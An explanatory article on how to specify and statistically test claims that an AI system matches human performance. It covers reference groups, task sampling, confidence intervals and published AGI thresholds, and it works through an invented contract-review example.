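# How to define and test, statistically, when an AI system matches human performance

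## What it means to say that an AI system matches human performance

Researchers, companies and journalists call an AI system "human level" when it does about as well as people at some task. The comparison goes back to 1950, when the mathematician Alan Turing proposed the Turing test, a game in which a machine tries to pass for a person in typed conversation. Most comparisons today are between the scores of people and an AI system on the same benchmark, which is a fixed set of questions or tasks. The resulting claim of human equivalence is that the AI system performs as well as a stated group of people on a stated set of tasks, within a stated margin.

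Claims about whether AI matches human performance often leave the terms of the comparison unstated, so they can reach opposite verdicts. In February 2026, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment in *Nature* by Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), answered yes. Erika Johnson of UC San Diego, where the work began, describes their standard as a series of tiers. The lowest requires basic literacy and adequate conversation, the next requires olympiad gold medals and PhD-level problem solving, and the top one requires revolutionary scientific breakthroughs. The comment placed the best language models on the lower two. Five months later, The College Fix's *‘Far from human level’* (2026) reported on a Berkeley study in which popular models scored below 25% on job tasks from more than 50 industries.

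Both results can be right, because olympiad problems differ from job tasks and medallists differ from average workers. A score below 25% also doesn't show how far a system is from human level unless we know what people score on the same tasks, which could be 30% or 95%. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) attributes such contradictory headlines partly to the mix of tasks in each benchmark and the sample of people used as the reference. Chen and colleagues concede that for general intelligence "any exact threshold is inevitably arbitrary" (*Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, Daily Nous). For a narrower claim about one kind of work, evaluators can at least choose the threshold in advance and defend it.

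### One result, three claims

Take an invented example. A company builds an AI system that reviews contracts. On a test of 400 contracts the system gets 82% right, and lawyers who review the same 400 get 80% right. (The company, the system and the numbers are all invented.)

The company might say that its system is as good as the average lawyer. That claim compares two averages, and the test does at least measure them.

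A claim that an AI system matches lawyers might instead mean that it is as good as most of them. Testing that claim requires the spread of the lawyers' scores, not just the average. Suppose that eight out of ten lawyers score 90% and the other two score 40%. Their average is 80%, so a system that scores 82% is above average but does worse than most of the lawyers.

The claim might instead be that the system can replace a lawyer, and the 400 contracts are very little evidence for that. A lawyer also finds out what the client wants from the deal and answers for the advice afterwards, and no item in the test (an item is one question or task) tests either. The decision to replace a lawyer also depends on price. *Parthenon Law* (2026) tested a legal AI system on Harvey LAB, a real benchmark of 1,251 legal matters, and put its cost at $0.81 a matter, against an estimated $4,399 for human work.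 Based on its accuracy, the same study still rates the system a draft assistant. No lawyers have worked through those matters under controlled conditions, so there is no human score to compare with the system's. A law firm could sensibly buy such a system at that price without anyone knowing whether it matches a lawyer.

### The five parts of a claim

For others to be able to check a company's claim that its AI system matches human performance, the company has to specify the system and its settings, the reference population, the task population, the conditions and scoring, and the decision rule with its margin.

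The same model can perform differently depending on its instructions, so naming the model does not fully specify the system. UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* describes a Turing test in which interrogators chatted with a person and a language model at once, then picked the one they thought was human. They judged OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to be the human in 73% of games when its instructions gave it a character to play, and in 36% when they did not. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers on AI capabilities, examines three reasons a published result can lag behind what AI can do: the model's age, its tier within its family, and its configuration. A result from an old, cheap or badly configured model supports a claim only about the system tested, not about AI in general.

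The reference population is the group of people whose performance the system has to match, and it needs a more specific description than "humans". *H-ARC* (2024), which measured people on a set of abstract visual puzzles, notes that its average reflects "how a paid Internet worker from Amazon Mechanical Turk will typically do", and at a particular rate of pay. Sometimes the group is smaller than "humans" suggests. In *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance*, Cowley, Natter and colleagues (2022) found a claim that a program had beaten humans at classifying images, based on a comparison with only one human annotator.

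The task population is the full set of tasks the claim is about, and the test items are a sample of it. *New Report*, a 2026 summary of guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes two things a score can measure. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the particular questions in the test, and generalized accuracy is performance across the wider universe of similar questions. Two AI systems can differ clearly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. The invented company presumably cares about contracts that its customers have yet to sign, so it needs generalized accuracy.

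The claim also depends on the test conditions and the scoring. A human baseline, the measured performance of a sample of people on the same tasks, depends on how long they had and what help they got. *HumanVQA* (2026) checked the reports behind 101 benchmarks for AI models that work with images, and found a human baseline in 49 of them and a time limit for the people in one. Unequal conditions can also favour people. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) mentions comparisons in which people get instructions and practice trials and the model gets neither.

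The answer key can also be flawed. Ying, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, gave 117 people items from nine benchmarks. Participants' answers matched the official ones 69.7% of the time on average, but only 45% of the time on a task about whether a remark is supportive, where random guessing would give 50%. An AI system that had learned the key for that task perfectly would look superhuman, yet most people would disagree with about half of its answers. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) found no real evidence that the language models of its day were superhuman, but added that without properly designed tests nobody could claim that people were still ahead either.

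The last element is the decision rule, which defines what result would count as a match. It needs a margin, the largest difference in performance that is still too small to matter. AI Impacts (2014), a research group that studies the future of AI, asked whether AI would be "human-level" if it replaced every hairdresser and gave slightly worse haircuts for far less money. This can't be determined statistically, so someone who knows the consequences of a bad haircut, or a missed clause, has to set the margin before seeing the results.

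With all five parts in place, the invented company's claim might run like this:

> On supplier contracts of up to thirty pages, the March release of the system, with its standard instructions and one attempt per contract, is at most five percentage points worse than commercial lawyers with at least five years in practice. The lawyers have an hour for each contract and the same written guidelines as the system. Two senior lawyers mark every answer without knowing who produced it. The claim stands if the entire 95% confidence interval for the difference (system minus lawyers) lies above minus five points.

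It would make a poor advertisement. But a rival could rerun the test, and it could fail.

### From 400 contracts to all contracts

The confidence interval in that last sentence deals with luck. The 400 contracts are a sample, and the population is every contract that the claim covers. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends treating test questions in just this way, as random draws from a much larger pool that nobody sees. A different draw of 400 would have given a slightly different score. The standard error is the typical size of that wobble, and for answers that are simply right or wrong it is

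$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

where $p$ is the share of right answers and $n$ the number of items. For the invented AI system, $\sqrt{0.82 \times 0.18 / 400}$ comes to 0.019, or 1.9 percentage points. For the lawyers, with one answer per contract, it is 2.0 points. Because of the square root, halving the standard error takes four times as many contracts.

A 95% confidence interval is the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. That gives 78.2% to 85.8% for the system and 76.1% to 83.9% for the lawyers. The 95% means that if many evaluators each drew their own sample and computed an interval this way, about 95 in 100 of the intervals would contain the true value.

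The claim is about the difference between the two scores, which has its own standard error, $\sqrt{SE_{AI}^2 + SE_{lawyers}^2}$, or 2.8 points. The observed lead of two points therefore has an interval from −3.4 to +7.4. Miller points out that this calculation wastes information when both sides answer the same questions, because a contract that is hard for one is often hard for the other. Subtracting the scores contract by contract cancels some of the shared difficulty. With a correlation of 0.5 between the two sets of scores, the standard error of the difference would drop to 2.0 points and the interval would run from −1.8 to +5.8.

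Evaluators often report a p-value as well. It starts from a null hypothesis, the assumption being tested, which here is that the system and the lawyers would score the same across all such contracts. The p-value is the probability of seeing a gap at least as large as the observed one if that assumption were true. For the invented result, without the contract-by-contract subtraction, it is about 0.47, so chance alone would produce a gap of two points or more, in either direction, in nearly half of all such tests. Researchers usually want a p-value below 0.05 before they reject the null hypothesis, so the company cannot say that its system beats lawyers. It also cannot say that the two are equal, because 0.47 is not the probability that they are equal, and a very small test would give a high p-value almost regardless of the truth. Showing that a gap is small requires an equivalence test, which,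 if it succeeds, shows that the difference is smaller than the margin in both directions.

These calculations assume that each answer is a separate piece of evidence. If the 400 contracts came from twenty clients who each reuse one template, they provide less evidence than 400 unrelated contracts would. Miller gives the example of a reading test with several questions on each passage, where the standard error was 0.44 without allowance for the grouping and 1.34 with it. The same problem arises with people, since forty contracts read by one lawyer tell us less about lawyers in general than forty contracts read by forty lawyers. AI systems have an extra source of noise, because most of them choose their words partly at random. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for these calculations, warns that two tests of the same model can differ by more than the reported gap between two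 models. Averaging several runs on each contract reduces that noise, but not the uncertainty that comes from which contracts happened to be in the test.

### The score and the ability behind it

A benchmark score can have a narrow confidence interval and still measure the wrong quantity. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity*, a textbook chapter on measurement, describes a hypothetical coding benchmark with very stable scores whose items all come from a popular tutorial website. The top models are those trained on the website, so their scores are repeatable but measure memory rather than coding ability. Adding more items from the same website would shrink the standard error without correcting this problem.

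People usually want to know about ability, the lasting property of a test-taker that produces the scores and would carry over to contracts with other wording. Nobody observes ability directly, and a score can overstate it if the test-taker has memorised answers. A score can also understate ability, as when a tired lawyer misses a clause she would normally catch, or when a language model gives the right answer a higher probability than the wrong one but cannot produce the required answer format.

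Statistical models that estimate ability need a rule for turning it into a chance of success, and the usual choice is the logistic curve:

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here $x$ can be any number, and in the simplest case it is the test-taker's ability minus the item's difficulty. When ability equals difficulty, $x$ is 0 and the chance of success is 50%. At $x = 1$ it is 73%, at $x = 2$ it is 88%, and at $x = -2$ it is 12%. The curve is steep in the middle and flattens towards 0% and 100% without reaching either.

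The curve's shape changes how big a gap looks. In the invented example, 82% corresponds to $x = 1.52$ and 80% to $x = 1.39$, so the system leads by 0.13. A move from 96% to 98% is also two percentage points, but it is 0.71 on the $x$ scale, more than five times as far. Romero and colleagues cite evidence that real success rates follow the curve quite well as simple tasks, such as addition and anagrams, get harder and as longer jobs take more time. Item response theory, a family of models that predict success on an item from ability and difficulty, builds on this curve.

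### Matching people, passing for one, and working like one

Whether an AI system matches human performance is a separate question from whether it seems human, and the Turing test shows how much the two can differ. In the UC San Diego experiments, the models given a character to play did not win by knowing more. Ben Bergen, one of the researchers, says they won because they made mistakes as a human would, and he thinks the test increasingly measures "humanlikeness". Interrogators picked GPT-4.5 as the human in 73% of games. They picked Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B, which had the same instructions, in 56%, which the researchers could not distinguish statistically from an even split. Interrogators who pick GPT-4.5 over the person as often as 73% of the time have noticed some difference between the two and drawn the wrong conclusion from it.

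*Can Machines Imitate Humans?* (2022) ran 72,191 Turing-like tests across six language and vision tasks and found almost no correlation between how well an AI system imitated people and how well it did on conventional measures of performance. Passing also depends on the judge, since simple AI judges were better than the human judges at telling machine answers from human ones. The invented contract system's speed might reveal within a second that it is a machine, but that would not change its 82% result.

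Matching human performance is also different from working in a human-like way. Ying and colleagues use "human-level" for matching or exceeding human accuracy, and "human-like" for showing similar patterns of error, uncertainty and disagreement. Both terms describe behaviour, and they note that a system could reach human-like judgments through entirely non-human internal workings. Which standard matters depends on the task. An experimenter who uses a model in place of people in a psychology study wants it to reproduce human errors too. Ying and colleagues say that copying those errors could do harm in theorem proving. Human errors are also no use to a client who needs a contract checked.

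Some philosophers think that performance alone does not prove intelligence. Tim Maudlin, for example, argues in the comments at Daily Nous that a big enough look-up table could give all the right outputs and nobody would call it intelligent. This is a serious objection to the claim that AI has general intelligence, but it has no force against a claim of human equivalence, which is only about the quality of the work. A table that covered every contract in the task population would match the lawyers, but one that covered only the 400 contracts in the test could pass without matching them.

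### Ways of making the comparison

Evaluators have four main ways of comparing people and AI systems. The simplest is to take the difference between their scores on the same items, as in the contract example. Where work has no answer key, judges can compare two pieces of it, and a rating model then turns the wins and losses into positions on one scale. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) compares AI work with that of professionals from 44 occupations. A third way is to place people and AI systems on one ability scale, which is possible even when they took different tests. *Mapping AI capabilities to human expertise* does this by adding human baselines to a ranking of models. The fourth way, used by the evaluation group METR, is to measure a task's difficulty by how long people take to finish it, and then find how long a task an AI system can complete. Newsroom America's *Media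 Monitor* (2026) reports METR's latest results.

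## Choosing the people to compare with

The invented contract system gets 82% right, and whether that matches human performance depends on which people it is compared with. Suppose lawyers' individual scores on the 400 contracts follow a bell curve with a mean of 80% and a standard deviation of 6 points (roughly, the typical distance between one person's score and the mean). Suppose also that adults with no legal training average 55%, with a standard deviation of 10 points.

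The system's score of 82% is 0.33 standard deviations above the lawyers' mean, since (82 − 80)/6 = 0.33. If the lawyers' scores follow a bell curve, that puts the system at the 63rd percentile of lawyers. The same calculation for untrained adults gives (82 − 55)/10 = 2.7, which puts the system above more than 99% of them. But three lawyers who each read every contract and settle the answer by majority vote would score about 90% if they made their mistakes independently, which is higher than the system's score.

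| Who takes the test (invented numbers) | Their score | The system, at 82% |
|---|---|---|
| Average untrained adult | 55% | far ahead |
| Average lawyer | 80% | slightly ahead |
| Lawyer at the 90th percentile | 88% | behind |
| Majority vote of three lawyers | about 90% | behind |
| Best of 100 lawyers | about 95% | far behind |

### Matching the group to the decision

For most practical decisions, the right comparison is with whoever would do the work if the AI system did not. For a tenant who would otherwise read the lease alone, that is an untrained adult, and 82% is a large improvement over 55%. For a company that now sends its contracts to staff lawyers, the comparison is with those lawyers. If a second lawyer checks every review before it reaches the client, the comparison is with the two lawyers together, and a system that beats the average lawyer could still lower the quality of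 the work.

Experts are the usual reference for dangerous knowledge. The fear is that an AI system will let a beginner do something that used to take years of training, so the system should be compared with people who have that training. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities, gives this reason for measuring experts. It also warns that the word "expert" is imprecise. A virologist who has never grown a culture in quantity may have a doctorate in the right subject and still know little about the step that worries people.

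Percentiles suit selective employers. A firm that recruits only from the top quarter of lawyers should compare the system with the 75th percentile, which is 84% in the invented example; the system's score is lower. But estimating a percentile takes more data than estimating an average. If each lawyer reads only 40 contracts, luck alone can give their scores a standard deviation of up to 6.3 points, so equally skilled lawyers could seem to differ as much as those in the example. The system's score is also uncertain. Its 95% confidence interval, 78.2% to 85.8%, runs from the 38th to the 83rd percentile of lawyers, even if we treat the distribution of lawyers' scores as known exactly.

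### Why the best human keeps getting better

People who call an AI system "superhuman" often mean that it beats the best person, but the best score in a sample depends on how many people are in it. A randomly chosen invented lawyer has a 0.63 chance of scoring below the system's 82%, so the chance that all of $n$ lawyers do is $0.63^n$. That is 25% for three lawyers and 1% for ten, so at least one of ten will almost certainly beat the system. The top score averages 89% among ten lawyers and 95% among a hundred. Among a thousand it would be about 99%, although a bell curve isn't believable that close to a perfect score. An evaluator who wants a superhuman result can therefore make one more likely by testing fewer people. With only one annotator, as in a case Cowley and colleagues found, the best human and the average human are the same person.

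The top scorer is also partly lucky. In the invented example, chance accounts for about 2 of the 6 points of standard deviation when each lawyer reads all 400 contracts. The best of a hundred lawyers, who scored 95% the first time, would score about 93% on average on a new set of contracts.

Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, consider requiring a system to beat the highest score in the human sample, but note that the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to quantify. The 99th percentile is a steadier target because it does not rise with sample size, but evaluators still need enough people to estimate it. A sample of 50 people has only a 39% chance of including anyone from the top 1%, and raising that chance to 95% takes about 300 people.

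Sometimes the comparison doesn't require a sample of people. If the task is a mathematical problem that no one has solved, the reference population is everyone who has tried it, and they all score zero. This is the clearest use of "best human" as a standard, but very little ordinary work is like this.

### One lawyer or three

The 90% for three lawyers comes from counting the ways in which a majority can be right. If each is right with probability $p$, the vote is right when all three are right or when exactly two are:

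$$p^3 + 3p^2(1-p)$$

At $p = 0.8$ this is 0.512 + 0.384, or 89.6%. The formula assumes that the lawyers' mistakes are unrelated, which is probably false, because a badly drafted clause can mislead all of them. Suppose instead that every lawyer gets the easy half of the contracts right and has a 60% chance on each contract in the hard half. The average lawyer still scores 80%, but voting adds nothing on the easy half and raises accuracy on the hard half only to 64.8%. The committee then scores 82.4%, about the same as the AI system. Voting lowers accuracy on clauses that most lawyers misread.

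The same thing happens when evaluators take a majority vote over a language model's own answers. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) gives scores for the o1 model with a single answer per question and with a majority vote over 64 answers. On a mathematics exam for strong high-school students, voting raised o1's score from 74.4% to 83.3%. On a set of graduate science questions, it raised the score only from 77.3% to 78.0%, although an earlier version, o1-preview, gained five points from voting on the same questions. Evaluators therefore can't calculate a committee's score from its members' average. They have to run the committee, or at least have several people answer every item and count the votes afterwards.

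Whether a committee is a fair comparison is a separate question. Three lawyers cost three times as much as one, while the company can run its system three times for very little. A committee makes sense as the reference where institutions already rely on one, as with a second reader in a hospital or a panel of judges. Forecasting studies often use the median of a group of proven forecasters for the same reason.

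### Published thresholds

Most published definitions of human-level AI pick one of these groups and apply it across a wide range of tasks. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) uses percentiles. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, which usually means AI that can do most of what people can do with their minds.) The lowest AI level, "Emerging", is equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better. "Competent" starts at the 50th percentile of skilled adults and "Expert" at the 90th. *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives* (2024) lists the remaining two levels as "virtuoso", above 99% of people, and "superhuman", above all of them. Morris and colleagues have since renamed the virtuoso level "Exceptional". A general system is rated at a level if it reaches that level on most cognitive tasks.

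The percentiles cover only adults who have the relevant skill. For writing in English, the comparison is with adults who are literate and fluent in English. This restriction is sensible, but it makes the result depend heavily on how the skill is defined. If the skill in the invented example is practising law, the contract system's 82% makes it Competent, and it would need about 88% to be Expert and 94% to be Exceptional. If the skill is reading a contract, nearly all the adults in the comparison are laypeople, and the same 82% is close to Exceptional. The labels also aren't comparable across tasks, since the median literate adult is easier to match than the median surgeon.

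Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, compare AI systems with a well-educated adult, and rule out comparison with a "superhuman aggregate" of everything that educated people know between them. They take ten broad abilities from a standard theory of human intelligence, including reading and writing, working memory and speed, and give each a tenth of the total score. A system that matches a well-educated adult on everything scores 100%. GPT-4, a 2023 model, scored 27%, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%. Both got zero on storing new long-term memories. Hendrycks and colleagues call their target "human-level" rather than "economy-level" AI because the test leaves out specialised job skills, so a system could score 100% and still be no use to a law firm.

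Opinions differ on how well this specifies the reference population. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares families of AGI definitions, rates it highly for naming a precise group for which test norms already exist. Burnell and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, say that existing efforts, including this one, lack robust comparisons with human performance. Both points seem right, since it is possible to name a precise group without testing a sample of it.

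Burnell and colleagues propose testing a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education (in the United States, a high-school degree) as the baseline. These adults take the same tasks as the AI system, with the same instructions, answer format and tools. The sample is broad in order to capture the range of human ability. It leaves out children and people with less education because Burnell and colleagues also care about real-world work, which draws on knowledge that people mostly acquire by adulthood and through schooling. The evaluators then report what share of the sample the system outperforms on each of ten faculties, such as attention, reasoning and social cognition. For a system about to be used in a particular job, Burnell and colleagues ask for separate tests on that job.

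In their account, a system that scores above the median on all ten faculties would match at least half of the sample. That is true of each faculty separately, but few people would score above the median on all ten. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would. With a correlation of 0.5 between each pair, which is a generous assumption, one in eleven would. The standard set by Hendrycks and colleagues has the same problem, since many well-educated adults have a poor memory or are slow at arithmetic. An average-person threshold becomes demanding when a system must meet it on every faculty, and this disadvantages current AI systems, whose abilities are very uneven, more than it would a system with even abilities.

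Definitions of superintelligence usually compare the system with groups of people rather than individuals. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, describe it as a system more capable than large organisations of humans. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) requires the system to beat ensembles of experts by a set margin, for example two standard errors, in every family of tasks. Standard errors shrink as the test gets longer, so a system could fail a short test and pass a longer one without improving. In the contract example, with scores subtracted contract by contract, a two-point lead over the average lawyer was one standard error with 400 contracts and would be two with 1,600. A margin in percentage points doesn't have this problem.

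### One set of questions, several human scores

David Rein and colleagues built GPQA, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level biology, physics and chemistry, and tried to write questions that a web search would not answer. Its best-known part, GPQA Diamond, has 198 questions with four options each, so guessing gives 25%. Rein and colleagues reported that experts in the relevant field got about 81% of the Diamond questions right and people with PhDs in other fields about 22%. In 2024 OpenAI recruited its own experts with PhDs, who scored just under 70% on the same questions, according to Human Progress' *In awe scientists impressed by latest ChatGPT model o1*.

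OpenAI's o1 scored 78%, above one sample of experts and below the other. OpenAI announced that it was the first model to surpass human experts on the benchmark, but added that this did not make o1 more capable than a PhD in all respects. o1's scores also varied widely by subject, from 92.8% in physics to 64.7% in chemistry when it gave a single answer per question, so it may well have beaten the physicists easily but not the chemists.

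Much of the gap between 81% and 70% probably comes from how the Diamond questions were chosen. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) says a question was kept only if both expert validators answered it correctly and most of the non-experts got it wrong. If the human scores then come from those same validators, this rule raises the experts' score and lowers the non-experts' score. Applied strictly, it would put the experts at 100%, so the builders must have allowed some expert errors. Selection can also explain the non-experts' 22%, which is lower than guessing would give and so makes no sense as a measure of what PhDs know. If three people guess at random on a large set of questions, and we keep only the questions that at most one of them got right, they score 17% on those questions. OpenAI's experts played no part in the selection, so their 70% is the better estimate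 of what a new expert would score, provided those experts worked in the right fields and tried hard.

Other figures given for Diamond were measured on a different set of questions. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* gives 65% for experts and 34% for non-experts on the larger GPQA set of 448 questions. The experts' score rises to 74% after discounting questions they later identified as flawed. *USA* (2026), a paper on training language agents, reports the same 65% and 34% as scores for Diamond. A model scoring 68% would beat the experts if their score were 65%, but would fall short of either of the real Diamond figures. The difference no longer matters for the strongest models, since Epoch AI's *RIP classic benchmarks* calls GPQA "clearly saturated", but it does affect the date at which AI can be said to have passed the experts.

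### What evaluators leave out

GPQA is one of the better-documented cases. Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025), in *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency*, drew up a checklist from the literature on measurement and used it to review 115 human baselines in AI evaluations. They concluded that existing methods are not rigorous or well documented enough to reliably measure differences between people and AI. Romero and colleagues, one of whom is Wei, list the recurring faults as small or convenient samples, people and models answering different sets of questions, and scores reported without their uncertainty. *HumanVQA* audited image benchmarks and found that 28 of the 49 reports with a human baseline do not say how many people took part.

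The number of people tested can decide the result. With a standard deviation of 6 points, the average of five lawyers has a 95% interval of at least ±5.3 points, which is more than the five-point margin in the company's claim. With thirty lawyers, the interval is about ±2.1 points. McCaslin and colleagues, who draw heavily on Wei and colleagues, recommend calculating before the test how many people it needs to detect a difference of a given size (a power calculation).

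Their reporting standard shows what a full account would contain. It asks for:

- the number of people, their qualifications and how the evaluators recruited them
- their scores, with the uncertainty, and any way in which their test differed from the model's
- how much time they had, how much they used, and which tools and sources they could consult
- what they were paid, and any sign that they did not try

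A panel that makes little effort or lacks the right expertise would set the bar too low. McCaslin and colleagues describe a made-up panel of 15 biologists who get eight hours, $200 an hour and bonuses for high scores. The panel averages 62%, with an interval from 51.7% to 72.3%, and its microbiologists do 13 points better on questions in their speciality than on questions outside it. Setting the bar too low makes a model look more dangerous than it is in a safety test and better than it is in an advertisement, where the evaluator has less reason to fix the problem. Lack of practice also lowers the bar, since people new to a test format lose marks for reasons unrelated to their knowledge.

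*SciPredict* (2026), which tests whether language models can predict the results of scientific experiments, reports its human baseline well. The baseline group is separate from the experts who wrote the questions. The paper says that 74.4% of the group have doctorates, gives their fields and countries, and matches each person to questions in their own area. They answered every question twice, the second time with the same background material that the models received. The percentages all fit a group of 39 people, which would include only seven physicists, so readers can give the physics scores less weight.

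### The whole world as the reference population

Romero and colleagues think that the habit of comparing AI with whichever sample is at hand needs a more thorough cure. They propose to measure everything against one reference population, everybody alive, and to express the difficulty of a question by how few of them could answer it. If a share $p$ of the world's people would succeed, the question's level is

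$$L = -\log_B(p)$$

where the base $B$ sets how much rarer success becomes with each level. With $B = 10$, a question that one person in ten can answer is at level 1, one in a hundred is level 2, and one in a thousand is level 3. An AI system that handles level 2 questions in some subject then does what one person in a hundred can do, whichever benchmark the questions came from. (Others anchor such scales with tiers of people, from laypeople to experts.)

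Nobody has given a test to a random sample of humanity, so Romero and colleagues have to estimate $p$. They start from tests with published human results: two international school assessments, PISA and TIMSS, a public set of reasoning puzzles called ICAR, the UK Biobank's short intelligence test, and a benchmark that 189 people in the United States and Britain had taken. Then they ask a language model to estimate from each result how the world population would do. For example, one PISA question gives a formula that links the length of a man's pace to his steps per minute and asks for his walking speed. Of the 15-year-olds who took it, 19% succeeded. The researchers give the model that figure and a description of the pupils, and ask what share of all humans would succeed, given their ages, schooling, health and how much they have forgotten since school.

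To check the method, they gave five models the success rate of a subgroup, such as women or one country, and asked for the rate in the full sample, which they knew. Depending on the model, the average error was 0.030 to 0.043 on ICAR, or 3 to 4 percentage points, and 0.121 to 0.164 on TIMSS. The paper's appendix reports that assuming everybody does as well as the subgroup gives an average error of 0.068 on ICAR and 0.129 on TIMSS. The language models therefore roughly halved the error on ICAR. On TIMSS, two of the five did slightly better than no adjustment and three did worse, and all five ranked the questions by difficulty less accurately than the unadjusted subgroup rates did.

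This check also doesn't test estimates for the whole world population, which is the population the scale is about. Extrapolating from women to all test-takers is a much smaller step than extrapolating from test-takers to everyone alive. When the models estimated the world population's success rates on ICAR, DeepSeek v3.1's estimates differed from the real test-takers' rates by 17 percentage points on average, and Grok 3's by 34. Some difference is to be expected, because most people in the original ICAR sample were students and about three quarters lived in the United States. But the two models' estimates for the same population also differ widely from each other, and there is no measurement to show which are closer to the true rates.

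Romero and colleagues then used these estimates to fit the base. They started from ADeLe, an existing set of rubrics that rates each question from 0 to 5 on 18 kinds of demand, such as knowledge or logical reasoning, and that originally assumed a base of about 10 for all of them. For each kind, they kept the questions where that demand was the highest, averaged their estimated difficulty at each rubric level, and drew a straight line through the averages. If the line has slope $m$, the base is $10^m$. The bases ranged from about 32 for volume (how long the task takes) to 1.3 for spatial reasoning, with 17 for attention, 6.7 for metacognition, 5.1 for knowledge and 1.6 for comprehension. One more level of volume therefore divides the share of people who succeed by about 32, while one more level of spatial reasoning divides it by only 1.3. The calibration is most useful for exposing such differences,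 which are hidden when an AI system is described as "at level 3" in both.

The exact values are uncertain. Each line is fitted to at most five points, and the fit for atypicality (how unusual a task is) explains only 12% of the variation. The slope for social reasoning was negative, which would mean that questions got easier as the rubric rated them harder. Romero and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of difficult examples.

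A deeper objection, which Romero and colleagues raise themselves, is that the language models reflect some populations better than others. They sorted the TIMSS countries into two clusters by how well the models had ranked the questions. The models' rankings had a correlation of about 0.59 with the real results in the cluster that included the United States, England, Australia and Ireland. In the other, which included Singapore, Korea, Finland, Egypt and Indonesia, the correlation was about 0.02, no better than chance. Romero and colleagues take this as a sign that the method fails predictably as cultural distance grows, but most of the world's people live outside the countries where it works.

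They also concede that "everyone alive" includes babies and people with dementia, so reaching the human level on this scale is easier for an AI system than matching healthy, educated adults. They reply that the reference population only fixes the unit, much as the size of the Earth once fixed the metre, and that evaluators can place any narrower group on the scale afterwards. That works for the metre because surveyors measured the Earth. The contract company needs a comparison with lawyers anyway, and placing lawyers on the scale would require testing them.

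## Choosing the tasks and the conditions of the test

Once the invented contract company has recruited its lawyers, it could give them 400 contracts that companies have published online or 400 from its customers' files. Either set gives a score out of 400, but the two scores are evidence of performance on different kinds of contracts.

The company's claim covers supplier contracts of up to thirty pages. To sample from that task population, evaluators need a list that stands in for it, such as every supplier contract that a group of customers signed last year. They then pick contracts from the list at random. Stanford AIMS Lab says that builders of AI benchmarks often skip this step and use whatever data already exist. The standard error doesn't account for differences between contracts that were easy to collect and the rest.

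Even careful tests often use tasks that were convenient to collect. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished research calculations from specialists in theoretical physics. The mix of topics partly reflects whom the organisers knew and which fields produce answers that are easy to check. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, working as an agent (a language model with software that lets it use tools), solved 49 of the 50. If the problems were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 90% to 99.6%. (Adding 1.96 standard errors to the score would give an impossible upper limit of 102%, so this interval uses a formula suited to scores near 100%.) But the interval applies to problems that these organisers' contacts would send in, and we can't tell from the 50 problems alone how well those represent theoretical physics as a whole.

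### Strata and weights

A random draw can also miss rare but important work. Suppose that 80% of the customers' contracts are short and 20% are long, but the long ones carry 80% of the money at stake. Evaluators can stratify, which means dividing the population into groups and sampling each one separately. Say they draw 200 short contracts and 200 long ones, and the system gets 90% of the short ones and 74% of the long ones right. (These numbers are invented too.)

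| How the company weights the two groups | The system's score |
|---|---|
| Equally, as in the test | 82% |
| By number of contracts | 87% |
| By money at stake | 77% |

All three are correct summaries of the same answers. A customer who wants to know how often the system will be right needs the second, and one who worries about expensive mistakes needs the third. The company has to choose before it sees the results, because the lawyers' score also changes with the weights, and some mixes can reverse which side is ahead. Estimates of the length of task an AI system can complete also depend on the task mix.

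Weighting changes the standard error too. If group $h$ has weight $w_h$, a share $p_h$ of right answers and $n_h$ items, then

$$SE = \sqrt{\sum_h w_h^2 \, \frac{p_h(1-p_h)}{n_h}}$$

With equal weights, this gives 1.9 points. Weighting by money raises the figure to 2.5, because most of the score then depends on only 200 contracts. The figure would have been 2.1 if the company had drawn 80 short and 320 long contracts instead.

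### Tasks chosen because AI fails them

Many benchmark builders deliberately keep the items that AI systems get wrong. Suppose the company starts with 1,000 contracts, on which its system and the lawyers both score 80%, and keeps only the 200 that the system got wrong. If the lawyers' mistakes are unrelated to the system's, the lawyers still score about 80% on those 200 while the system scores zero, so the filter has turned a tie into a human lead of about 80 points. If half of the system's errors were due to chance and would not recur, the system would score 50% on a second run without having improved.

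The ARC-AGI benchmarks, which consist of visual puzzles that test-takers have not seen before, use a milder filter: their builders look for tasks that are hard for AI and easy for people. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two to ten people attempted each task in the second version, ARC-AGI-2, and that at least two members of the public solved it. Humans therefore score 100% as a group because tasks were included only if people could solve them, and an individual could score much lower. This filter is useful for finding abilities that AI lacks, but the size of the resulting gap is weak evidence about puzzles in general. The gap also changes over time. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the tests, now lists a score of 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2 for OpenAI's GPT-6.2.

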